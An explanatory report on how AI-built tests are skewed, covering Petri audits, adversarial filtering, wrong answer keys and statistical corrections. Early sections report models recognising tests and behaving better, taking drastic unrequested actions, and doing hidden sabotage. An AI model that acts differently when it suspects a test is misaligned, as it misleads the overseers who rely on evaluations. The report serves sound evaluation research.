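Anthropic's other tool, Petri, covers many behaviours at once. A model called the auditor follows a short scenario description, plays the user and the tools, and can pursue whatever comes up in the conversation. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. People still supply many of the ideas, which limits the auditor's influence on the choice of subjects, but the auditor determines how the temptation develops in each conversation. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's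 method, about 1,150 handwritten descriptions led to 2,300 conversations with each model.

### Realistic scenarios can be easier to pass

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so the tools' developers try to make scenarios realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages before the test-taker sees it and returns implausible ones for rewriting. The researchers also rewrote the scenario descriptions, adding concrete names and places and making opportunities to misbehave less obvious. Together, the two changes reduced how often Claude models recognised a test by a median of 47%.

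The changes also reduced how often several models took drastic actions that nobody had asked for. In the transcripts, some models seemed to have missed the opportunity to act, which now came later and among more mundane material. Disguising a test better can therefore weaken the temptation, and a low score may mean only that the model didn't notice the opportunity.

Human reviewers can check realism, but their approval is limited evidence. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two people each reviewed 160 generated scenarios for correct labels, realism and sensible tools. They passed the scenarios in 307 of 320 judgments (95.9%), and each of the 13 rejections came from only one reviewer. The high pass rate suggests that obvious faults were rare, but the lack of any shared rejection suggests that the reviewers had no common standard for subtler ones. They also didn't rate how tempting the scenarios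 were.

### Does a different generator change the result?

Different models given the same assignment write noticeably different scenarios. Gupta and colleagues asked four models to write questions to test for political bias. GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral questions, Grok 4 wrote more that leaned towards the Democrats, and Kimi K2 wrote more that leaned conservative. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 wrote mostly questions asking for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 wrote mostly questions about policy. Giving the generator two example questions made its questions more politically charged, and giving it access to the two American parties' websites made them more neutral.

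That experiment compared the questions but did not measure test-takers' results. A second experiment did, keeping the scenarios the same and changing the model that played the user. When most models played the user, the instructed and ordinary versions of a model differed by about six points on the ten-point scale for growing enthusiasm. When GPT-5 played the user, they differed by only one point, so a developer who used it could have concluded that the behaviour was barely present.

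Rankings are only partly stable under such changes. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured their own work, then repeated the ranking under different settings. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match. It was 0.66 when they changed the number of examples, but 0.38 when they changed how much the generator and judge reasoned. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so the second result is hard to distinguish from chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still the least biased under almost every setting, which suggests that the tool can identify a clear winner more reliably than it can order the other models.

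Even a scenario that names no country can reflect the generator's assumptions. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) extended Bloom with scenarios set in 12 countries. On political bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.78 out of 10 when no country was named and 2.72 across the 12 countries. The scenarios without a country had concentrated on the American divide between conservatives and progressives, while the others raised matters such as religion and colonial history. Naming a country can also raise a score. Kimi K2's score for carrying out hidden sabotage when instructed rose from 4.67 to 8.31.

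These results don't establish which score is right. The scenarios may differ in temptation as well as in culture. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the majority of human annotators on only 68% of sample cases. The annotators also disagreed with each other about what counts as each behaviour. On four of 11 questions, the majority in one country gave the opposite answer to the majority in another.

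*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) provides a counter-example. Different models wrote scenarios about people in emotional difficulty, and each model family kept its characteristic way of responding whichever model had written them. The template may have limited how much the generators could skew the set, because it fixed the length of the opening message and barred the user from asking for a particular kind of support. A change of generator could also alter the rate of a harmful behaviour while leaving response styles recognisable.

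### A model's style can make real use look like a test

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how a model's writing affects whether a conversation looks like a test. They collected transcripts of people using six models and had each model judge about 50 transcripts from every model. The "generator" here is the model that responded to the user, not a model that wrote test items. Since all the transcripts came from real use, the generator's identity should ideally have made no difference.

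The identity of the generating model explained 11.25% of the variance in the judgments, compared with 27.08% for the identity of the judge and only 3.21% for particular pairings of judge and generator. Every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use, and models were only slightly less likely to label transcripts from their own family as tests. The generator's effect was therefore mostly a reaction to certain models' writing that the judges shared, unlike self-bias, which favours one test-taker.

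Users might also bring different tasks to different models. To separate the effect of tasks from that of the models' style, the researchers kept only the first user message and showed it with either the original response or a new one written by the judge. Replacing the response reduced the generator's share of the variance from 2.8% to 1.0%. It also reversed the pattern for Opus 4.5, whose users' tasks looked the most like tests once its own responses were replaced. Style therefore seems to matter more than tasks, though tasks also have some effect.

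The experiment varied the assistant's side of the conversation, but an auditor writes the user's side, so it is indirect evidence that changing the auditor would change how often test-takers recognise a test. More directly, the researchers asked three models about transcripts from 13 benchmarks. Petri's were the hardest to recognise as tests, but GPT-5.4 still called them tests 62% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 91% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 97%, averaged over the questions put to each model. Models may notice less often when they aren't asked.

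Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, including cooperation with misuse. For the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, judges who could see such signs concluded that awareness of being tested had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of audit conversations, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the system card gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

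## What happens when questions are kept because models fail them?

To keep a test of skill from becoming saturated, developers can run a model, called the *adversary model*, on candidate questions and keep the ones it fails. This reverses truncation by removing easy questions instead of hard ones. But a model can fail a question because the question is hard, because the answer key is wrong, because the model has a weakness that others don't share, or by bad luck, and the failure looks the same in every case.

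### Filtering questions and writing against a model

In *adversarial filtering*, a developer starts with a pool of questions and removes the ones the adversary model tends to answer correctly. The developers of CHASE did this when they discarded most of the problems GPT-4o-mini could solve. In *adversarial collection*, people write questions, immediately see whether the adversary answers correctly, and keep trying until it fails.

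*Adversarial NLI* (2019) used the second method for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man is playing the guitar" contradicts "The man is asleep". The researchers built the dataset, known as ANLI, in three rounds. In each round, people wrote questions that the current model got wrong, and the researchers trained a stronger model for the next round.

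A set can also combine filtered and unfiltered questions. *TruthfulQA* (2021), which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, has 437 questions that its developers filtered against the largest GPT-3 model and 380 that they didn't filter. This lets the developers compare models on each part.

### AFLite, step by step

The simplest filter removes every question the adversary gets right. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a less direct one called AFLite, which tries to remove questions that give away their answers. If most of the contradictions in an NLI dataset contain the word "not", for example, a model can score well without understanding the sentences. AFLite works like this:

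1. Train the adversary briefly on a small part of the data, then use it to turn every other item into a numerical embedding.
2. Train a very simple classifier to predict the answers from the embeddings, using a random part of the items.
3. Have the classifier predict the answers to items it wasn't trained on. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with different random parts.
4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
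5. Remove the items with the highest scores, provided they reach a chosen threshold.
6. Go back to step 2 with the remaining items, and stop when a round removes only a few.

*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) used AFLite with 20 classifiers and a threshold of 0.8. At that threshold, AFLite removes an item that the classifiers predict correctly 90% of the time but keeps one that they predict correctly 70% of the time.

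Since the classifiers are simple, most of the filter's power comes from the embeddings. A stronger adversary's embeddings contain much of the information needed to answer, so the classifiers can predict the answers to more items and the filter removes more.

The filter can make an old test much harder. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that the best model on SNLI, a widely used natural language inference dataset, scored 63% after filtering, a 30% drop.

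### Eighteen adversaries

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined how much the choice of adversary matters. They filtered the evaluation questions in four datasets with 18 different adversaries, then tested separately trained versions of the same 18 models on every filtered set. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, test natural language inference, and the other two test common sense with multiple-choice questions. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the scores are dated, but the experiment isolates the adversary's effect because every adversary filtered the same original questions.

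Filtering the questions with a stronger model, or "adversary", produced a harder set for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa. Guessing would give about 33%.

But the rankings became unstable. On the MNLI and SNLI sets filtered with strong adversaries, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few extra correct answers could move a model up several places. On the common-sense sets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order changed with the adversary. Phang and colleagues point out that some instability is natural when models are close to guessing on most of the remaining questions. Even so, a developer comparing models would have ended up with a harder test that separated them less well.

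Filtering also put models related to the adversary at an extra disadvantage. When the tested model and the adversary came from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Some of this would happen even if filtering scrambled the ranking at random, because the top model can only fall. But scrambling would also have moved some low-ranked models up, so the extra disadvantage is probably real.

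The surviving questions were also more contentious. Five people had labelled each question in MNLI and SNLI, and the answer key was the label that at least three of them chose. Labellers mostly agreed on the questions AFLite removed in its first round, whichever model was the adversary, but they agreed less on the surviving questions when the adversary was stronger. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

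### What later models did on adversarial sets

Phang and colleagues also tested their models on ANLI after training them on ordinary NLI data. About half did no better than chance on the first round of questions, and most did no better than chance on the second and third. Only the largest DeBERTa models, which came out after ANLI, beat chance in those later rounds.

The adversary for those two rounds was RoBERTa-Large, and a newly trained version of it scored well below chance on them. The writers must have found questions that consistently led RoBERTa-Large to the wrong answer, because if the original model had failed only by chance, the new version should have done at least as well as guessing.

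The results were similar on AdversarialQA, a reading test whose writers tried to fool three models, called adversaries, in turn. Questions written against stronger adversaries were generally harder for every model, though stronger models still did relatively better. Only two of the three adversaries were among the models tested, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether adversaries' scores fell more than those of other models.

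Questions that are hard because of weaknesses in one generation of models can quickly become easy for the next. The 2021 survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* gives the example of SWAG, an adversarially filtered test of common sense from 2018. Most models did poorly on it when it was published, but it was "solved" soon after the release of BERT, a new kind of language model.

### Why wrong keys gather among the survivors

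Suppose a pool has 1,000 questions and 3% of the answer keys are wrong. The model used as the filter correctly answers 90% of the 970 questions with correct keys, so it fails 97 of them. It is also marked wrong on 95% of the 30 questions with wrong keys, or 28.5 on average, because it rarely gives the same wrong answer as the key. Keeping only the questions marked wrong removes about 87% of the pool but only 5% of the questions with wrong keys, so the share with wrong keys rises from 3% to about 23% (28.5 of 125.5).

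A better adversary makes the problem worse:

| Adversary's accuracy on correctly keyed questions | Correctly keyed questions kept | Wrongly keyed questions kept | Share of survivors with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 485 | 28.5 | 6% |
| 90% | 97 | 28.5 | 23% |
| 95% | 48.5 | 28.5 | 37% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 28.5 | 75% |

Something similar happened in R-Zero's self-play, where selecting questions that divided the solver let through a growing share of invalid ones.

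The result changes if the adversary also wrote the keys. If it repeats 70% of its own mistakes, its answers match 21 of the 30 wrong keys, and the filter removes those questions. The nine that remain make up about 8% of the surviving questions if the adversary is 90% accurate. Using the generator as the adversary can therefore leave fewer wrong keys, but the surviving questions will still be skewed towards the generator's weaknesses.

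Real test sets show the same concentration of errors. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, pooled 23,250 questions from 18 tests for models that can interpret images. All 12 models they used were marked wrong on the same 695 questions, and manual checks found that 27.8% of the 695 were defective. Some had wrong answer keys, some were ambiguous, and on others the grader could reject a correct answer because of its wording, rounding or format.

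This figure is close to the 23% in the example, but partly by coincidence, because the study used 12 adversaries and counted more kinds of defect. A better comparison is the 3.3% average rate of labelling errors that Yuan and colleagues cite for ten major benchmarks. The definitions differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that universal failure is a strong warning sign of a defect. It isn't proof, though, since the reviewers found nothing wrong with 72% of these questions.

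### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known recent test built from model failures. Experts wrote the questions, and the organisers screened them against leading models of the time (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). A public error-reporting programme ran until March 2025, and the organisers settled on 2,500 public questions that April, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*.

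The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents. The audit found that about 29% of the exam's biology and chemistry questions had answers that were incorrect or misleading according to published research. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and weren't required to fully check its accuracy.

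Phan and colleagues later reported that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. For biology, chemistry and health, the figure was 18%, or 25% under a rule closer to FutureHouse's. Much of the difference between the audits therefore comes from their rules for counting an answer as wrong. Experts who disagree with the answer key can also be mistaken.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough audit. Reviewers at Alibaba and outside experts examined all 2,500 questions in the exam. They accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain because they couldn't settle them. Some of the revisions changed only the accompanying explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so the 73% of questions that were revised or left uncertain were not all wrong.

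One of the corrected questions concerns a technique for speeding up language models, in which a draft model suggests words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question asked how often the target accepts the draft's suggestions when both are the same model. The correct answer is "always", but the answer key had "less than always", on the grounds that hardware operations introduce tiny numerical differences. A model that understood the technique would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass the screening.

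The table compares scores on the text-only questions before and after the revision. "Changed questions" are those whose wording or answer the reviewers revised.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
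| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The scores also suggest that the reviewers changed roughly 26% of the questions in the text-only exam. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall, and most of the other models' scores give almost the same percentage.

Before the revision, these questions looked like some of the hardest in the exam. Afterwards, all four models scored higher on them than on the exam as a whole, so errors accounted for much of their apparent difficulty. However, Zhai and colleagues used models to suggest repairs and check answers, so some of the new keys may be biased towards answers that models tend to give. The revision left the four models in the same order but narrowed Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 from 7 points to 5.

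Newer models score much higher. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5%. Scores have less room to rise than that figure suggests, because even a perfect model would lose marks on every question with a wrong answer key. Phan and colleagues have introduced HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep updating.

### Failing by chance

A model may fail a question once and answer it correctly the next time. If a developer keeps questions after a single failure, the adversary will therefore do better on a retest without having improved. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Here is a hypothetical pool of 1,000 questions:

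| Type of question | Number in pool | Adversary's chance of success | Kept after one failure | Correct on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually solved | 500 | 90% | 50 | 45 |
| Borderline | 300 | 50% | 150 | 75 |
| Never solved | 200 | 0% | 200 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 60% | 400 | 120 |

The adversary solves 60% of the pool, and the 400 questions it fails are kept. Its score on those questions is therefore 0%, but on a retest it solves 120 of them, or 30%, so the original score makes the set look harder than it is.

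A retest doesn't make the comparison with other models fair, though. Another model might also solve 60% of the pool but have strengths and weaknesses unrelated to the adversary's. It would score about 60% on the kept questions, twice the adversary's retest score, although the two models are equally good. If it had exactly the same strengths and weaknesses as the adversary, it would also score 30%. Real models fall between these two scores, with close relatives of the adversary nearer 30%.

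Keeping only questions that the adversary fails three times in a row reduces the effect of luck. About 238 questions would remain, and the adversary would solve 8% of them on a retest. But it would never solve 84% of the remaining questions, and most of the questions with wrong answer keys would be in that group.

Humanity's Last Exam shows a small effect of this kind. Phan and colleagues report that four of the models used for screening scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished exam. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

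The effect seems larger in *ARCH-B*, a test of architectural understanding. Parikh and García del Castillo y López (2026) had a program generate 2,200 multiple-choice questions, such as which photograph shows the building in a floor plan. They ran four models on the questions and kept only those that at most two models answered correctly. After a manual review, 354 questions remained, on which the four models had given 565 correct answers in total during screening.

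Three of those models later took the finished test and gave 645 correct answers in total. Even if all 565 earlier correct answers had come from these three, their success rate would have risen from 53% to 61%. Differences in prompts or settings may explain part of this, but some rise is expected from regression to the mean.

### Does the method restore room at the top?

The main argument for adversarial selection is that it restores room at the top much more cheaply than writing hard questions would. The evidence from ARCH-B is fairly encouraging. The 25 models tested scored between 10% and 84%, and no question was solved by all of them or by none. The screening results also predicted how hard the questions would be for models that hadn't taken part:

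| Screening models that were correct | Questions before review | Questions after review | Share kept | Other models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of four | 147 | 33 | 22% | 29% |
| One of four | 256 | 77 | 30% | 41% |
| Two of four | 610 | 244 | 40% | 59% |

Parikh and García del Castillo y López conclude that the difficulty doesn't just reflect the screening models' own weaknesses. The last column supports this, but wrong answer keys would also make a question hard for every model, so the manual review matters. Two researchers had to agree that each question was valid and solvable, and the questions that all four models had failed were the least likely to be kept. Not every discarded question was defective, because the researchers also removed some to balance the set.

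The screening rule was also mild enough to limit the disadvantage to the adversaries. GPT-4.1, one of the four adversaries, finished fourth in the final ranking, ahead of the much newer GPT-5.5. A question that GPT-4.1 and one other model solved could stay in the set, whereas a rule requiring every adversary to fail would have removed it.

Filtering was less successful for *ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026), a test of actuarial science, the mathematics of insurance and pensions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI's o3 checked them. Schmidt then kept the 100 questions that the evaluated models most often got wrong. Four of the 50 models in the published results still scored 98%, which leaves almost no room to measure whether a new model is better than they are.

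Filtering can't make a question harder, so the finished test can be no harder than the hardest questions in the pool. The 50 models included many weak ones, and a question that most of them fail can still be easy for the best. If Schmidt had counted only the strongest models' failures, there might have been too few questions for a test, and a larger share of them might have been defective. About one in six of the generated questions had failed o3's second check but stayed in the pool with a warning.

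The scores of 98% suggest that few of the final answer keys are wrong, because the four models agree with nearly all of them. This agreement is limited evidence, though, because o3 is one of the four and two of the others also come from OpenAI, so these models may share some of the mistakes that o3 missed as a checker.

Asking questions without answer options left more room for improvement than filtering did. The best model scored 87% on a separate set of 100 calculation questions in this format. The two sets contain different questions, so the comparison isn't exact, but without four options to pick from, a model has to work out the answer itself.

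MMGist is the best argument for a moderate filter. Yuan and colleagues first removed questions that models could often answer without seeing the image, then those on which 12 models averaged more than 90% accuracy. They then used automatic rules, model judges and human reviewers to check the remaining 8,831 questions, and removed 1,569 (18%) as defective.

On MMGist's final 7,262 questions, the best of 27 models averaged 66.8% across seven skills. The models' ranking correlated at 0.98 with their ranking on the original pool, whereas AFLite produced unstable rankings. The models ranged from small open ones to leading commercial ones, which makes a stable ranking easier to get. Still, MMGist's rule removes only questions that nearly every model can answer, so one model's weaknesses have little influence on which questions remain.

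## How can the skew be measured and corrected?

A developer with only one AI-built test can't tell whether a model did well because it is capable or because the test suits it. To find out, the developer needs questions from a second generating model or an independent source, preferably both.

### Crossing generators with test-takers

In a crossed design, several models each write a test, and then every model takes every test. Here are made-up scores, in percent, for three models:

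| Test-taker | X's test | Y's test | Z's test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 75 | 74 | 79 | 76 |
| Y | 63 | 74 | 73 | 70 |
| Z | 57 | 62 | 73 | 64 |
| Average | 65 | 70 | 75 | 70 |

The row averages show that X is the strongest test-taker, and the column averages show that X also wrote the hardest test. If only these two effects mattered, X would score 76 + 65 − 70 = 71 on its own test. It actually scores 75, and the extra 4 points are the interaction between generator and test-taker, which measures self-bias. Every model in this table gains 4 points on its own test and loses 2 on each of the others.

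All three models have the same advantage on their own tests, but simply comparing each model's score on its own test with its scores on the other two would hide this. X scores 1.5 points lower on its own test, while Y scores 6 points higher and Z 13.5 points higher. Zheng and colleagues give the same warning about the family gaps in BenchBench.

With 200 questions per test, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 4-point interaction in a single cell is weak evidence. The average over the three own-test cells is more useful because its standard error is about 1.5 points. Crossing also can't reveal a skew that all the generators share. If X, Y and Z all leave out the hardest questions, all nine scores will be too high, and the interactions may look normal.

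A developer with only one generator can still check which models each stage of construction favours. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) describes a set of programming problems built only with DeepSeek models, so that any favouritism would stay within one family. It tracks models' scores on 3,600 problems through each stage. Removing simple problems lowered a small Qwen model's score more than the DeepSeek models' scores. Having DeepSeek-R1 criticise the problems raised R1's own score, but it also helped o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than it helped DeepSeek-V3, which had written the code. A filter can therefore favour a kind of model, such as reasoning models, as well as a family. This method can't detect bias in the first drafts, because there is no earlier stage to compare them with.

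### Anchor items

Anchor items, which are independently written questions of known difficulty, can reveal a skew that all the generators share. Each model being tested answers both the anchors and the generated questions. The developer estimates each model's ability from the anchors alone, then uses those abilities and the models' results on the generated questions to estimate each question's difficulty. For example, if a model of ability 1 solves a generated question in half its attempts, the question's difficulty is about 1. If all the generated questions fall below 1, the set lacks hard questions, even if many generators contributed to it.

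Sun and colleagues place new questions on an existing scale by fixing the abilities of a panel of models at the values estimated from the original benchmark and choosing, for each question, the difficulty that best explains how often each model solved it.

Anchors take a lot of work because people have to write them, check them and keep them out of training data. If a model was trained on the anchors, the estimate of its ability will be too high, and the generated test will seem unfairly hard for it. The anchors also have to measure the same skill as the generated questions.

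A question's known difficulty may not carry over to a new setting either. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares questions in English with their versions in other languages. After adjustment for overall ability, an average of 48% of the tested questions in a set of school maths problems, and 32% in MMLU, differed significantly in difficulty between English and the other language. Across both sets, the average change was enough to move a model's chance of success by about 22 percentage points. English anchors would therefore be a poor basis for a test in Swahili, where 69% of the MMLU questions shifted in difficulty.

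### Questions that favour one family

A crossed table compares whole tests. To find the particular questions that favour a family, researchers look for *differential item functioning*, or DIF. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) defines it as an item having different statistical properties for groups of equal ability. The simplest version adds one term to the formula for a correct answer:

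P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − b + d)))

Here d is a family's extra advantage on that item. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success when d is 0 and a 73% chance when d is 1.

The ability estimate has to come from outside the suspect test, such as from anchor items. Otherwise, if every question in X's test favours X equally, X's estimated ability rises and no single question stands out.

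Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested how much such questions affect rankings on five established benchmarks, using models from five families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. For each benchmark, they kept the half of the questions with the least family DIF, while preserving the mix of topics and difficulty. They chose these questions using models published by one half of the people and organisations, then scored models published by the other half.

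The overall rankings barely changed, but many close results did. On four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places, compared with only 11% to 25% when equally large sets of questions were kept at random. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, about a third swapped in both cases. No family gained consistently, so the results are stronger evidence that one-point leads are unreliable than that a benchmark is biased.

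DIF doesn't prove that a question is unfair, because a model family can be better at the skill the question tests. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), two models differ by only seven correct answers across 5,761 reasoning questions, yet one is better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction. Removing every question with DIF might therefore hide differences that users care about. Zheng and Yang had two language models label the content of 250 high-DIF questions and 250 matched controls, and found no broad type of content that explained the DIF.

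The analysis also needs many models. Zheng and Yang had responses from at least 1,823 models for each benchmark, and they cite work showing that standard item response methods can be unreliable with few models. A developer with ten models can look for large interactions but shouldn't expect to identify individual biased questions.

### Can weights restore the hard questions?

If the checks removed too many hard questions, a developer can give the remaining ones more weight. The usual weight is 1 divided by the pass rate. In the five-level example, where the generator had to solve each question twice, the weights are:

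| Level | Pass rate | Weight | Survivors from 1,000 candidates | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 0.960 | 1.04 | 192 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.23 | 162 | 200 |
| 3 | 0.490 | 2.04 | 98 | 200 |
| 4 | 0.160 | 6.25 | 32 | 200 |
| 5 (hardest) | 0.010 | 100 | 2 | 200 |

Each level again counts for a fifth of the score, which corrects the truncation on average. But there are only two level 5 questions, so a model that happens to solve one of them gains 10 points. The standard error of test-taker A's score is about 6.4 points, compared with 1.2 points if A had answered all 1,000 candidates.

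A standard formula for the effective number of questions, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), gives about 45 for this set of 486.

Reweighting cannot restore a difficulty level if none of its questions pass. The chance that no level 5 question passes is 67% with 200 candidates and still 13% with 1,000.

The weights can also magnify errors in the answer keys. In the earlier example of a filter that accepts any two matching answers, about 14% of the questions had wrong keys, and most of those were at level 5. If that set were reweighted to give each level equal influence, questions with wrong keys would count for about 28% of the score. Capping the weights limits both problems but brings back the truncation. With a cap of 10, the two level 5 questions in the table would count for only 2.4% of the score.

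In practice, unlike in the example, difficulty level isn't the only thing that determines which questions survive. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) applied this kind of correction to a measure of whether models' answers follow from their written reasoning. The true figure over all problems was 50.7%, but using only the problems that the model had answered correctly gave a higher figure. Weighting by the number of reasoning steps removed only 23% of the gap, and a more flexible version removed 34%. Much of the gap probably remained because step counts missed much of what made a problem likely to be answered correctly. Extreme weights weren't the reason, since the largest was under 4.

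A related method weights each question by the inverse of the test-takers' solve rate, which gives hard questions more influence without requiring a record of what the checks removed. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes a version that caps the weights. But a question with a wrong answer key often has a solve rate near zero, so it would get the largest weight allowed.

### What item response models can and can't fix

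Item response models adjust for an easy mix of questions without using extreme weights. An evaluated model gets more credit for solving a hard question than an easy one, so two tests with different mixes can give comparable estimates of ability.

Statistical corrections can't make up for questions that provide little information about a model's ability. In item response theory, a question with a discrimination of 1 provides P × (1 − P) units of information, where P is the model's probability of answering correctly. A question that a model answers correctly half the time provides 0.25 units, and one that it answers correctly 95% of the time provides 0.0475. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so reaching a standard error of 0.2 takes 100 of the harder questions or about 526 of the easier ones. If a model answers every question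 correctly, the test gives only a lower limit on its ability.

Running the same questions again doesn't fill a gap in the difficulty distribution. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within such a gap, no number of repeated attempts can guarantee better-than-chance odds of detecting the improvement.

The adjustment also doesn't remove self-bias. If a generator scores higher on its own questions because the answer key contains the same mistakes it makes, the item response model will count those gains as ability.

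### Writing questions to a measured difficulty

If a level of difficulty is missing, the better solution is to write questions for it. A developer can set a quota for each level, but the levels should be based on measured solve rates because generators' own difficulty labels are unreliable. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), which tested models on questions from a Brazilian national exam, recommends using the models' difficulty estimates only to decide which questions to try first. People should then review those questions and pilot them with real test-takers.

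BenchFill, the method that Sun and colleagues developed, fills gaps in existing benchmarks like this:

1. Find the largest gap in difficulty and aim for its midpoint.
2. Pick four existing questions with difficulties close to the target.
3. Have a model write four variants of each, with nearby questions and their measured difficulties as examples.
4. Have a model check the answers and a panel of models attempt the questions, then estimate each variant's difficulty.
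5. Repeat for up to eight rounds, starting each time from the questions closest to the target.
6. Have human experts review the closest one before it enters the benchmark.

The researchers added three questions to each of eight benchmarks. This reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 33% on average, close to the 35% that perfectly placed questions would have achieved. The same number of variants generated without the gradual search achieved 18%. The chosen questions' estimated difficulties were within 0.01 of their targets on a scale from 0 to 1. Their true difficulties are probably further away, because choosing the best match from up to 128 noisy estimates favours those that are close to the target by chance.

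BenchFill addresses gaps in difficulty and, with human review, limits the number of wrong answer keys. It requires many attempts by many models for every question added. It works only between difficulties that the benchmark already covers, so it can't add questions harder than the hardest one already there. Adding many variants of a few original questions could also make a test more repetitive.

### Changing the keys, filters and reviewers

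Taking the answer key from a program or from source data addresses both wrong keys and truncation, but it limits the test to subjects where such a source exists. The way the problems are constructed can also introduce its own skew, as it did with integration problems.

Fixing the answer key in advance, as RankJudge does, may not be enough if a model still has to write a question that fits it. Tang and colleagues estimated how hard each pair of conversations was for judges and removed the hardest pairs, where wrong labels were concentrated according to both a human audit and a separate training experiment. The remaining labels are more trustworthy as a result, but some of the discarded pairs were probably correctly labeled and just very hard.

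A developer can verify and filter questions with model families that won't be part of the comparison. This reduces self-bias in the keys and prevents a test-taker from losing marks because it served as the adversary. But the best checkers are often the models the developer most wants to compare, and a weaker verifier may reject more hard questions, which brings back truncation. Using models from a different developer doesn't guarantee independence either. They can share errors, as measured earlier, and *AutoCodeBench* points out that families increasingly train on one another's outputs, which makes bias harder to trace.

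Human reviewers can work more efficiently by checking the questions that models fail. In the earlier example of adversarial filtering, reviewers who checked only the questions that the adversary failed, about an eighth of the set, would find 95% of the wrong answer keys. If the adversary had written the keys and tended to repeat its mistakes, they would find only 30%. The failures should therefore come from models outside the generator's family, and reviewers should also check a random sample of the questions those models solve.

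Reviewers also miss flaws. Zheng and colleagues had two people look for fatal flaws in 146 generated questions. The two agreed on 97%, but mainly because both found nothing wrong with most of the questions. The figures imply that both reviewers flagged only one of the five questions that either flagged. On questions that few people can solve, reviewers may also reject sound questions because they can't confirm the answer.

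### SILENCER's combined remedy

Yuan and colleagues designed SILENCER to reduce self-bias by using several generators. It has four parts:

- **Shared attributes:** Each generator first lists topics and other features that the questions should have. It then sees every generator's list and combines the best entries before writing. This addresses the tendency to choose subjects that suit the writer.
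- **Cross-paraphrasing:** A randomly chosen generator rewords each question, so that no model sees only its own style.
- **Key calibration:** All the generators answer the question. The original writer then sees their answers and explanations, and decides whether to change its key.
- **Weighted ensemble:** The researchers combine the tests, taking more questions from those whose results agree with the combined results. They recalculate the weights until they settle.

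The table shows the average self-bias for mathematics and how closely models' scores on the test correlated with their scores on the human-written MATH benchmark.

| Version | Self-bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Single generator, no correction | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| Shared attributes only | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| Cross-paraphrasing only | 0.107 | 0.80 |
| Key calibration only | 0.111 | 0.83 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.84 |
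| All three, tests combined equally | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| All three, tests combined with weights | 0.014 | 0.94 |

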